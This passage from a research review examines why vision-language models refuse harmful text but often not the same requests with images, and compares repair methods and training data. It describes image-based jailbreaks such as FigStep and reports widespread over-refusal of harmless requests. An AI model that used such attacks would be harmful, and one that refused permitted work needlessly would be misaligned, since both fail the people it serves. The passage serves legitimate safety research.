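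The evidence about pictures is weaker. In the refusal layers, the average states of a picture and its caption were much less similar to each other than CLIP's representations of the same pair were. This is a correlation, and similarity scores from different models don't share a common scale.

Xu and colleagues then added the caption's average state to every image token. The models avoided toxic answers more often, especially when the addition was in the refusal layers. This shows that a model can refuse with an image in the input, but it does not establish that poor alignment had prevented refusal, because the added state also gives the model information from the harmful caption.

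Their training method, TGA, tests the account more directly. During visual training, an extra loss pulls the average state of each picture towards that of its caption at every layer, and a related text from a database is added to the input as a guide. The training includes no safety examples with pictures. A VLM trained this way on a Mistral backbone avoided toxic answers for 30.8 percent of gun pictures, compared with 1.95 percent for LLaVA-1.6 on the same backbone. Across the seven subjects, its rate of avoiding toxic answers to pictures was between 53 and 77 percent of the backbone's own rate on captions.

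Better alignment therefore seems to carry over some of the refusal behaviour. Part of the gain may come from the retrieved text, since the database contained 5,000 toxic texts. Even without that text in the input, the model did better than LLaVA-1.5.

### Drift caused by the modality

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept text, images and sound: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They computed each model's refusal direction from harmful text requests only, subtracting its mean internal state on the requests it answered from its mean internal state on the requests it refused. Since both groups of requests are harmful, this direction should reflect the decision to refuse more than the topic.

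They also computed the average difference between the model's internal states for a request in text and for the same request in other modalities, then removed the part along the refusal direction. They call the remainder the drift. In the visitor-badge example, the drift is the sideways shift of (3.2, −2.4).

When inputs had drifted further, the refused and answered ones overlapped more along the refusal direction, and the models gave harmful answers more often. Guo and colleagues call this overlap "safety geometry collapse". The finding is a correlation, and inputs of the same modality drift by similar amounts, with images alone drifting furthest. The trend is therefore partly a comparison of images with sound and text, which may differ in other ways too.

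Guo and colleagues then intervened by subtracting the drift g from the states:

h′ = h − λ · g

Harmful answers generally became less common as the strength λ increased. The subtraction itself doesn't push a state towards refusal. In the example, removing the drift moves the state from (6, −1) to (2.8, 1.4) but leaves its projection at 2.8. Any movement towards refusal has to come from later layers.

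Such movement did occur, and it was much larger for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. Among the harmful inputs, those the models had originally answered moved more than those they had refused. The models' internal states evidently contained some information about the harm that wasn't leading to refusals.

Too much correction made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so Guo and colleagues' method, ReGap, adapts the strength of the correction to the input. It first runs the model with a small correction and measures how far this moves the input towards refusal. If the input moves further than a set threshold, ReGap applies a strong correction. Otherwise, it applies a weaker one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after correction.

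| Model | Omni-SafetyBench, images | Omni-SafetyBench, video | MM-SafetyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 17.1 | 65.6 → 34.0 | 76.8 → 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 72.6 → 63.0 | 69.8 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 → 48.5 | 74.4 → 12.0 | 58.1 → 36.3 |

No overall score on the three tests of general ability fell by more than 0.8 points.

The drift was computed from a separate part of Omni-SafetyBench, so MM-SafetyBench is the harder test of whether the correction generalises. MiniCPM-o-4.5 barely improved on MM-SafetyBench, so a single average drift doesn't seem to describe what goes wrong in that model with every kind of image.

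### Requests that stop short of the boundary

Zhang and colleagues, the Wuhan team whose paired test showed large drops in refusal with images, also examined the hidden states of the four open models in that test. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but that most harmful requests with images do not reach it.

The refusal direction is the model's mean internal state on harmful text requests it refused, minus its mean state on harmless ones. The boundary distance, τ, is the median distance that the states of 20 harmless requests had to be moved along this direction before the model refused. τ was measured separately for text and for requests with images.

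Next, they took 50 harmless requests with images for each model and shifted the states by τ in three directions. They also measured how many harmful requests lay beyond the boundary without any shift.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama-3.2-Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless image requests refused after a push towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| after a push the opposite way | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
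| after a push at right angles | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful text requests beyond the boundary | 31.9% | 31.8% | 91.6% | 89.0% |
| Harmful image requests beyond the boundary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The pushes are interventions, so they show that a direction learned from text can control refusal when the input includes an image. The high numbers in the first row partly follow from the definition of τ as a push that makes the model refuse. The contrast with the other two directions is more informative, but the last of the three pushes is an easy control to pass. A space with thousands of dimensions has thousands of directions at right angles to any given one, and most of them probably have little to do with refusal.

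The last two rows show a correlation, and they fit the refusal rates from the paired test quite well. But in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the "intact" mechanism covers less than a third of harmful requests even in text.

### Moving requests across the boundary

Zhang and colleagues' repair method, MMAligner, trains the model to move harmful image requests just past the boundary. Write δ for how far a request lies beyond it, with negative values for requests that fall short. The safety loss averages, over harmful image requests:

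a · log(1 + exp(−δ)) + b · max(0, δ)²

The weights a and b balance the two terms. With both set to 1, the loss for a request is 2.13 at δ = −2 and 4.13 at δ = 2, with a minimum at about δ = 0.22, just past the boundary. The squared term discourages pushing states too far, which can make the model's answers incoherent. A separate loss keeps the states of harmless image requests close to where they were.

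The method used LoRA and needed only 200 pairs of text and image requests. After training, the four models refused at least 99.2 percent of 772 other requests from MM-SafetyBench and did about as well on VLGuard, a separate benchmark. Their average scores on two standard tests of visual ability fell by about 1.1 and 1.6 percent. Those tests are a poor measure of whether the models still answer harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a blind user's question about a photograph of police violence.

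The size of the improvement is uncertain. LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4 percent of the 772 requests before training, but only 0.6 percent of the full set of 972 in the paired test. The lower figure is about six refusals, so the two tests must have differed in inputs, scoring or both. This hardly affects the case for the method, because the final rates are so high.

In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained only the projector on the same 200 pairs, leaving the backbone unchanged, and average refusal rose from 38.1 to 70.8 percent. The same backbone refused far more often when it received the images in a different form, which points to a problem with premise 3. But the projector could also have learned to attach a general refusal signal to many images, and visual ability did drop by about 10 percent on one of the two tests.

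### Steering newer models with a text direction

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested text-derived directions in five VLMs released in 2025 or 2026. They subtracted the mean state of accepted harmless text requests from that of refused harmful ones. Then they asked three of the models to caption harmful and harmless pictures while amplifying each state's own projection:

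h′ = h + α · (h · d) · d

A state moves further towards refusal if its projection is positive and away from it if negative. In most layers, the models refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so the direction transferred from text to images. But at one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4 percent of the harmless pictures.

This happened because raw image states pointed towards refusal whatever the image showed. D'Incà and colleagues removed the shared part by running the model on 128 images filled with random colours and subtracting its average state on them. For example, if the projection onto the refusal direction is 7 for a harmful image, 5 for a harmless one and 6 on average for the coloured images, subtraction leaves +1 and −1. After the subtraction, the states for harmful images pointed towards refusal and those for harmless images towards acceptance. Eight coloured images worked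 almost as well as 128.

The complete method, MARS, pushes a state towards refusal only if its projection is positive after the subtraction. It pushes the state by the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text requests and one for accepted ones. MARS needs no training and chooses the layer without using harmful pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model refused to caption.

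| Model | Harmful, original model | Harmful, MARS | Harmless, MARS | Harmless, MARS without subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

This intervention is more informative than pushing only harmless requests, because the same procedure affects harmful and harmless pictures very differently. The text direction must therefore capture something about the pictures' content.

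The method also worked on video without any video data. When a harmless-sounding request came with a harmful clip, refusals rose from 28.8 to 88.2 percent for Qwen3-VL and from 26.2 to 78.2 percent for Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent for InternVL 3.5. These rates count only answers that contain fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they leave out safe answers that use other words.

Four of the five models kept their scores on MMMU, a test of visual knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3.5 fell 12.6 points, from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. That loss would matter to users, though D'Incà and colleagues describe the model's over-refusal as modest.

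The direction helps even when the backbone lacks strong safety training. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused only 33 of 100 malicious text requests, but the direction computed from those 33 still raised its refusal rate on harmful images by 28.1 percentage points.

### Can both findings about images be right?

D'Incà and colleagues found that a model's internal states for images lean towards refusal regardless of content, while Zhang and colleagues found that most harmful image requests fall on the safe side of the model's boundary. The two teams measured from different starting points, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

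D'Incà and colleagues projected the raw states, so anything that all images have in common affects the result. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how far a request lies from the average harmless request with an image, which removes whatever the image requests share, much as subtracting the coloured images does.

Suppose that adding any picture raises the projection by 6, so the average harmless request moves from 0.6 to 6.6. A harmful request with a picture might have a projection of 8. That is far above the text boundary of 3.1, so its raw state points strongly towards refusal. But if the model refuses image requests only from 10.6 upwards, the harmful request is 2.6 too low, and the model answers both.

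If this is right, the direction carries over from text to images, but the position of the boundary changes. A fixed text boundary would also be hard to reconcile with the MARS tests, where the original models refused at most 22.9 percent of harmful pictures even though their raw states leaned towards refusal. Zhang and colleagues call the boundary "text-derived", but they too had to measure its position again with images.

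Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by taking both measurements on one model, and the two studies have no models in common. Their tasks also differed: Zhang and colleagues tested requests for help with harmful activities, while the MARS experiments on pictures mainly tested captioning. A model can reasonably describe a photograph of a weapon but refuse to explain how to build one. Zhang and colleagues' AI judge also counted warnings and redirections as refusals, which a search for fixed phrases would miss.

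Guo and colleagues' analysis can't show whether images push requests towards refusal or away from it, because they removed the part of the drift that lies along the refusal direction.

### The image encoder also matters

A VLM normally receives its image vectors from one late layer of the image encoder. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) instead fed vectors from earlier layers to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. The models became more likely to answer harmful text requests, even though the accompanying pictures were harmless. Refusal can therefore fail because of how a picture is encoded.

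This intervention is artificial because the backbone was never trained on vectors from those layers. Bachu and colleagues reduced the effect by running PPO with the earlier layers' outputs as input. In one test of LLaVA-1.5, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.6 to 38.0 percent, averaged over the encoder's layers. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed.

### Forcing refusal is not recognising harm

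The main objection to the "intact mechanism" account is that a direction that can force refusal may not be the one the model uses to detect harm. Zhang and colleagues used such a direction to make models refuse harmless requests, which contained no harm to detect. Their result supports a limited version of premise 4, that a model can still refuse when its input includes a picture. It doesn't show whether the model detects harm in a picture.

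D'Incà and colleagues cite *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), a study of text models. If VLMs also encode the two separately, a low projection onto the refusal direction could have two causes. For example, given a photograph of a half-forged passport and the question "What is the next step?", one model might detect only papers on a desk, while another might detect the forgery but process the question as an ordinary request for help. Both would fall short of the boundary, but the first needs better perception and the second needs a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing.

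The way the directions are computed adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues and D'Incà and colleagues compare refused harmful requests with harmless ones, so their directions mix harm with refusal. Guo and colleagues compare only harmful requests, which separates harm from refusal better. A complementary test could use only requests that the model answers, and subtract the mean state of the harmless ones from that of the harmful ones. This would give a direction for harm without refusal, and researchers could then check whether the passport photograph moves a request along it.

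The evidence suggests that the models often detect harmful content. Removing the drift moved harmful inputs towards refusal much more than harmless ones, and subtracting the coloured images separated harmful pictures from harmless ones. In the V-DEAL tests on video, an instruction to look for harmful evidence almost eliminated harmful answers. For these models and benchmarks, it is therefore more plausible that the refusal mechanism is poorly triggered than that it is missing. However, some of the separation may reflect differences in style or subject between the harmful and harmless test pictures.

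None of this covers harm that comes only from combining a picture with a question. Zhang and colleagues designed their repair for harmful aims that a user could express in text alone, and they exclude harm that only an image can convey. The question about frying death cap mushrooms could be asked in text alone, but it expresses no harmful aim, so the repair wasn't designed for it either.

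## Which training data makes refusal hold across modalities

MMAligner and MARS repair refusal by acting on a model's internal states. Developers more often fine-tune a VLM on examples of the behaviour they want, as the SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V teams did with preference pairs. Researchers disagree about what these examples must contain.

One view is that text is enough, because a VLM gives all its answers through a backbone that text can train. Another is that training has to include harmful requests with pictures, because text can't train the model to recognise harm in a photograph. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, argue that the content of the training data hardly matters, because the model can still recognise what it should refuse and only needs enough examples of refusal, even refusals of harmless questions.

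### Text-only training

*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) describes an early version of the text-only approach, which trains the VLM's backbone on text through unlearning and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Unlearning makes harmful answers less probable, roughly like SFT with the sign of the loss reversed. The paper reports surprisingly good resistance to attacks that used pictures. The range of harms in the training data mattered much more than whether the data included pictures, and the paper concludes that any extra benefit from pictures is too small to justify collecting them.

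*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu et al., 2024) tested textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model gave safe answers to 99.8 percent of the harmful requests in SafeBench, but its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, fell from 29.8 to 0. It had started to repeat itself, and repeated words count as safe. The 2024 paper reports that unlearning preserves normal abilities, so the training settings may explain the collapse. Reversed SFT has no natural stopping point, since a probability can always get smaller.

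Ordinary SFT on text avoided this problem and did about as well as training with pictures. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, SafeBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | Qwen2-VL-7B, SafeBench | Qwen2-VL-7B, VLSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.6 | 25.3 | 87.2 | 77.5 |
| SFT on text | 96.4 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| SFT on images and text | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
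| DPO on text | 90.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| DPO on images and text | 96.6 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 100 |

Text training doesn't always work this well, even on older benchmarks. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, it only slightly reduced harmful answers to requests with images.

### When the question gives the harm away

Hu and colleagues doubt that high scores like those in the table show any understanding of pictures. In many benchmark questions, the wording already reveals what is harmful in the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage and define it with a judge J that labels a request safe or unsafe. An unsafe request with words T and picture I leaks if

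J(T, I) = J(T)

In other words, the judge reaches the same verdict without the picture. An invented example shows what changes when the clue disappears:

| Words | Picture | Verdict on the words alone | Verdict on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How do I finish forging this visitor badge?" | half-finished fake badge | unsafe | unsafe |
| "How do I finish this?" | half-finished fake badge | safe | unsafe |
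| "How do I finish this?" | half-finished birthday card | safe | safe |

Without the word "forging", the model has to recognise the fake badge. The birthday card is the matched harmless case, like the supermarket mushrooms.

Hu and colleagues estimated how common leakage is by using Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, as the judge. It labelled 54.8 percent of SafeBench requests unsafe with their pictures, and 54.4 percent unsafe both with and without them. These two figures differed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks. However, a judge that misses harm in pictures would also produce a small difference, and this one labelled almost half of SafeBench safe. They repeated the test with GPT-4o as the judge.

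They then built VLSBench, a benchmark of 2,241 requests without this leakage:

1. AI models wrote harmful questions, either from a list of dangerous objects and situations or from existing pictures.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each question to sound harmless. It also filtered out rewrites that still gave the harm away or had lost the original meaning.
3. An image generator made pictures for the questions that had none.
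4. An AI model and human checkers removed mismatched pairs and pairs that were safe.

Hu and colleagues report that on VLSBench, text-only training performed worse than training with images and text. Neither approach made the models reliably safe, and the benchmark remained difficult for models with 2 to 78 billion parameters. This supports the view that a model has to learn from images when the harm appears only in the image. The same experiments support text-only training for questions whose wording reveals the harm.

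The last step in building VLSBench removes the safe pairs, so the benchmark contains pairs like the fake badge but none like the birthday card. It therefore can't show how much of the advantage of image-text training comes from understanding.

### Safety neurons shared by words and pictures

Text and images may share part of the safety mechanism, even if text-only training falls short. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that respond to harm in both. They compared harmful pictures paired with harmless words, harmless pictures paired with harmful words, and pairs in which both were harmless.

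For each kind of input, they ranked the neurons in every layer by how active they were and how strongly they affected the model's state, then took the top tenth. They kept the neurons that ranked this high for both harmful pictures and harmful words, but not for harmless input. Shi and colleagues repeated this in six languages and selected the neurons that English shared with at least one other language.

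Switching these neurons off in Qwen3-VL-8B raised the share of unsafe answers from 30.7 to 50.4 percent when the harm was mainly in the picture, and from 19.6 to 51.0 percent when it was mainly in the words. Switching off randomly chosen neurons changed each figure by less than three percentage points. This is good evidence that some of the same neurons help the model handle both kinds of harm.

Shi and colleagues then trained only these neurons, about 0.03 percent of the model's parameters. Averaged over ten languages, the share of unsafe answers fell to 10.0 percent when the harm was in the picture and 6.9 percent when it was in the words. Training the whole model gave 17.7 and 9.3 percent, and training the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 19.3 and 12.4 percent.

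The paper calls its training data "English-only", but each example combines an English request with a picture. The results show that safety training in English carries over to other languages. They don't show whether training on text alone is enough, which could be tested by training the same neurons on requests without pictures.

### Harmful requests with pictures

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard as the first dataset for safety fine-tuning of VLMs. The cost of GPT-4V limited its training set to 2,000 pictures, of which 977 are harmful and 1,023 are harmless. Each harmless picture comes with both a harmless and a harmful question. In one conversation, the user first asks for the brand of a beer in a photograph, then how to make a fake ID to buy it. Wang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models became much safer and remained helpful, but warn that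 more sophisticated attacks might still succeed.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on VLGuard with text-only SFT on the same base models. One test was FigStep, an attack that prints a harmful request inside an image and adds harmless text. On InternVL2.5-8B, FigStep succeeded 38.8 percent of the time before training, 30.6 percent after text-only SFT, and 0 percent after training on VLGuard.

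Their other safety test, MSSBench, contains the matched cases that VLSBench lacks. It pairs the same harmless question with two pictures, one that makes it safe to answer and one that makes it dangerous, as if someone asked how to practise a golf swing in an empty field or in a crowded living room. The model should help in the safe situation and warn in the dangerous one. Ding and colleagues also tested a version of VLGuard with the same harmful requests but new answers, in which a larger model explains what is unsafe before responding.

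| Model and training | Correct in safe situations | Correct in dangerous situations | Sum minus 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.2% | 5.0% | 4.2 |
| with text-only SFT | 99.6% | 3.8% | 3.4 |
| with VLGuard | 64.4% | 62.1% | 26.4 |
| with VLGuard, new answers | 91.2% | 23.0% | 14.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| with text-only SFT | 99.3% | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| with VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 23.7 |
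| with VLGuard, new answers | 88.3% | 35.4% | 23.8 |

The last column, which Ding and colleagues don't report, roughly measures whether the model uses the picture. A model that ignores pictures and gives warnings at random 40 percent of the time would be right in 60 percent of safe situations and 40 percent of dangerous ones, so its two scores would add up to 100. Text-only SFT stays close to 100. VLGuard does clearly better, which supports training with pictures.

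Ding and colleagues are more critical of VLGuard, arguing that models trained on it warn in dangerous situations because they have learned to refuse most pictures, not because they recognise harmful intent. To test this, they paired the safe questions with a blank white image. The VLGuard version of InternVL refused 48.7 percent of these questions, compared with 42.5 percent with the original pictures and 38.0 percent without any picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 42.2, 32.6 and 17.6 percent. A blank image makes these models more cautious, but caution alone would not push the sums so far above 100. VLGuard seems to have taught the models to recognise danger to some extent, but also to refuse needlessly quite often.

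The new answers reduced the needless refusals and better preserved general ability. On a test with several images per question, Qwen2-VL scored 62.9 before training, 45.8 after VLGuard and 61.8 with the new answers. For InternVL, the new answers left the last column of the table almost unchanged, so they made the model less cautious but no better at telling the two situations apart. Qwen2-VL became worse at telling them apart.

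To teach the models to reason about pictures, Ding and colleagues built a training set of 4,000 requests, each with two images. In one example, images of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately but together suggest secret filming. Each answer contains a description of the images, reasoning about the danger and a safe response. Ding and colleagues call training on this set MIRage and report that it greatly reduced successful attacks on InternVL2.5-8B and raised its average on five general benchmarks by 0.83 percent.

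This supports training on harmful combinations of images and text, but it doesn't show that two images are better than one, because MIRage differs from the original VLGuard in both its harmful requests and its answers. The version of VLGuard with new answers is a fairer comparison, because its answers, like MIRage's, contain reasoning.

### Refusals without harmful content

Wang and colleagues (a different team from those behind UnifiedReward, mDPO and UniRL-Zero) tested which features of VLGuard matter. They mixed most versions of it with 5,000 ordinary examples. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. This probably overstates the danger, since a safety classifier gave lower attack success rates in early tests. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

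| Training data | Successful attacks, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard with ordinary examples | 0.2% | 77.2% |
| Random harmless pictures instead of VLGuard's | 0.2% | 79.2% |
| VLGuard's harmless questions removed | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| One fixed refusal without reasons | 0.1% | 70.8% |
| VLGuard without ordinary examples | 0.05% | 52.0% |

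Neither the pictures nor the reasons for refusing in the training data had much effect on whether attacks succeeded. The share of refusals did affect how often the models answered harmless questions. About two thirds of VLGuard's conversations end in a refusal, and adding 5,000 ordinary examples lowers that share to about a quarter. Without those examples, the four models in the study answered only 43 to 62 percent of the harmless questions.

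The one clear exception was a LLaVA-NeXT model with a Llama 3 backbone, for which the content of the pictures did matter. Of the FigStep attacks on this model, 38.4 percent still succeeded after it was trained with random harmless pictures, compared with none after it was trained with VLGuard's own pictures.

The experiment also kept the harmful questions. Wang and colleagues used no harmful content at all. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with a plain refusal, and added 5,000 ordinary examples. They computed the loss on only the first few tokens of the refusal. They report that this made LLaVA-1.5 much safer, and conclude that visual training had obscured the model's safety behaviour without erasing it.

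A lower refusal boundary could explain this. In the previous section's invented example, harmless requests with a picture had a projection of 6.6, harmful ones had 8, and the boundary was 10.6. Training on refusals might lower the boundary to 7.5, so the model would refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. Too many refusals in the training data might lower it to 6, and the model would then refuse both.

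This explanation holds only if the model can already tell the two kinds of request apart. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench print harmful words inside pictures, and a model that can read may recognise those words from its text training. The fake badge has no such words, so the results support training on refusals without harmful content as a defence against printed words, but not yet against harm that the model must recognise from what a picture depicts.

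The recipe also teaches a model to refuse ordinary medical questions. XSTest contains only text, so it can't show whether the model would still help a patient who sends a photograph of a surgical wound.

### The cost in harmless requests

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and it depends heavily on the test. Shi and colleagues used 218 ordinary questions from MM-Vet. After training, Qwen3-VL's refusals fell from 15 to 14, while Gemma 3's rose from 4 to 20. MOSSBench is a harder test because its harmless requests can look suspicious.

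*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses MOSSBench to compare several kinds of safety training on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. Scores on SIUO, the benchmark for cases like the death cap mushrooms, range from 0 to 100 here.

| Training | SIUO safety score | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | Average on five ability tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
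| VLGuard | 90.5 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| Think-in-Safety: SFT on safety reasoning | 88.8 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

After training on VLGuard, the model refused almost every harmless request. The smaller 4-billion-parameter version did too, with its refusal rate on these requests rising from 27.0 to 98.3 percent. These results are far worse than those in the other studies of VLGuard. The training set-up probably explains part of the difference, since Rong and colleagues updated the whole language model for three epochs and don't mention adding ordinary examples. VLGuard's short answers also don't suit a reasoning model. The model stopped using the answer format that the ability tests expect, which Rong and colleagues give as one reason for its low average score on those tests.

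SafeGRPO shows that harmful images and text don't have to cause over-refusal. Its 3,000 training examples come mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and GPT-5 labelled the picture, the words and their combination as safe or unsafe. During training, the model writes its own three labels and then answers. Its reward is

reward = ½ · label reward + ½ · behaviour reward

The reward has two parts, one for labels and one for behaviour. Both are zero if the model mislabels the combination of picture and words or gives its answer in the wrong format. Otherwise, the label reward is 0.5, plus 0.25 for correctly labelling the picture and 0.25 for correctly labelling the words, and the behaviour reward is 1 if the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

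Suppose the model is given the fake badge with "How do I finish this?" It labels the text correctly and the combination as unsafe, but fails to label the picture as unsafe. If it then refuses, its reward is ½ · 0.75 + ½ · 1, or 0.875. If it labels every part of the birthday card request correctly but still refuses, its reward is only 0.5. SFT on refusals doesn't penalize the model for refusing a harmless request.

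These results support training on harmful image-text examples together with explicit feedback on harmless requests. They don't isolate the effect of the data, because SafeGRPO differs from VLGuard in its labels, its training method and some of its examples.

Instructing a model to be cautious can also make it withhold useful answers, without any new training. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three VLMs ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. With the instruction, the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B declined rose from 0 to 32 percent on VQA-v2, a set of general questions about pictures. On POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, the share rose to 56 percent.

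Gupta and Chakraborty then suppressed a refusal direction inside the model while keeping the instruction. On VQA-v2, abstentions fell from 32 to 9 percent, while correct answers rose from 63 to 81 percent and wrong ones from 5 to 10 percent. The model had therefore declined many questions it could answer. On GQA, a test of visual reasoning, correct answers rose by 10 points but wrong ones rose by 13. This means that many of the abstentions on GQA were reasonable.

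This experiment tests a prompt about uncertainty, so it can't show which training data works best. It does suggest that researchers who report refusal rates should also check whether the model could have answered correctly.

### Refusals in the right form

The training examples may also need to match the kind of output a user requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* describes training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests for a location in a picture. The training set contained only 120 to 300 harmful requests, along with at least 1,400 harmless ones and 1,548 ordinary location tasks.

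The Asimov-2.0 benchmark covers dangerous instructions to robots, a subject absent from the training data. On requests for a location, refusal rose from 4.9 to 68.9 percent. It reached 97.2 percent for dangers to a person, but 59.0 percent for dangers to the robot and 64.0 percent for dangers to property. Over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 15.3 to 24.7 percent. The paper calls this modest next to the 95.0 percent that Rong and colleagues found after training on VLGuard, but the two studies used different model versions and training set-ups.

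Two variations show how much the form of the examples matters:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Asimov-2.0, location refused | Asimov-2.0, written answer refused | MOSSBench over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.9% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Safety examples in both forms | 68.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |
| Only requests for written answers | 3.0% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Only requests for locations | 71.3% | 84.8% | 55.0% |

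Safety examples with written answers didn't help at all when the user asked for a location, even though every example included a picture. Safety examples about locations helped with both kinds of request. The comparison isn't equal, because the version with only written answers had 20 refusals and the one with only locations had 100, but 20 were enough to improve the written answers.

Harmless training examples also have to match the kind of output requested. When the training data had no harmless requests for written answers, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. These results support training on harmful requests with pictures, as long as developers include the kinds of output the model will produce.

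### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

None of these studies tests text-only data, harmful image-text data and harmless refusals under equal conditions. Hu and colleagues used the same base models for text and image-text training, but different datasets. Wang and colleagues changed one feature of VLGuard at a time, but tested mainly attacks with printed words.

A fairer experiment could use one VLM, 1,000 harmful requests and three training sets. The first set would contain the requests as text, the second would move the harm in each request into a picture, and the third would contain harmless requests with pictures. All three would have the same refusals as answers, the same ordinary examples and the same number of training steps. The tests would need harmful requests with and without clues in the wording, matched harmless requests, and more than one kind of output.

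The researchers would also have to compare the trained models at the same level of over-refusal. Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones, and another refuses 75 and 10 percent. The first model may only be more cautious. To find out which training data works better, the researchers could train each model several times, varying the share of refusals in its data, and compare how many harmful requests the models refuse when both refuse, say, 10 percent of harmless ones.
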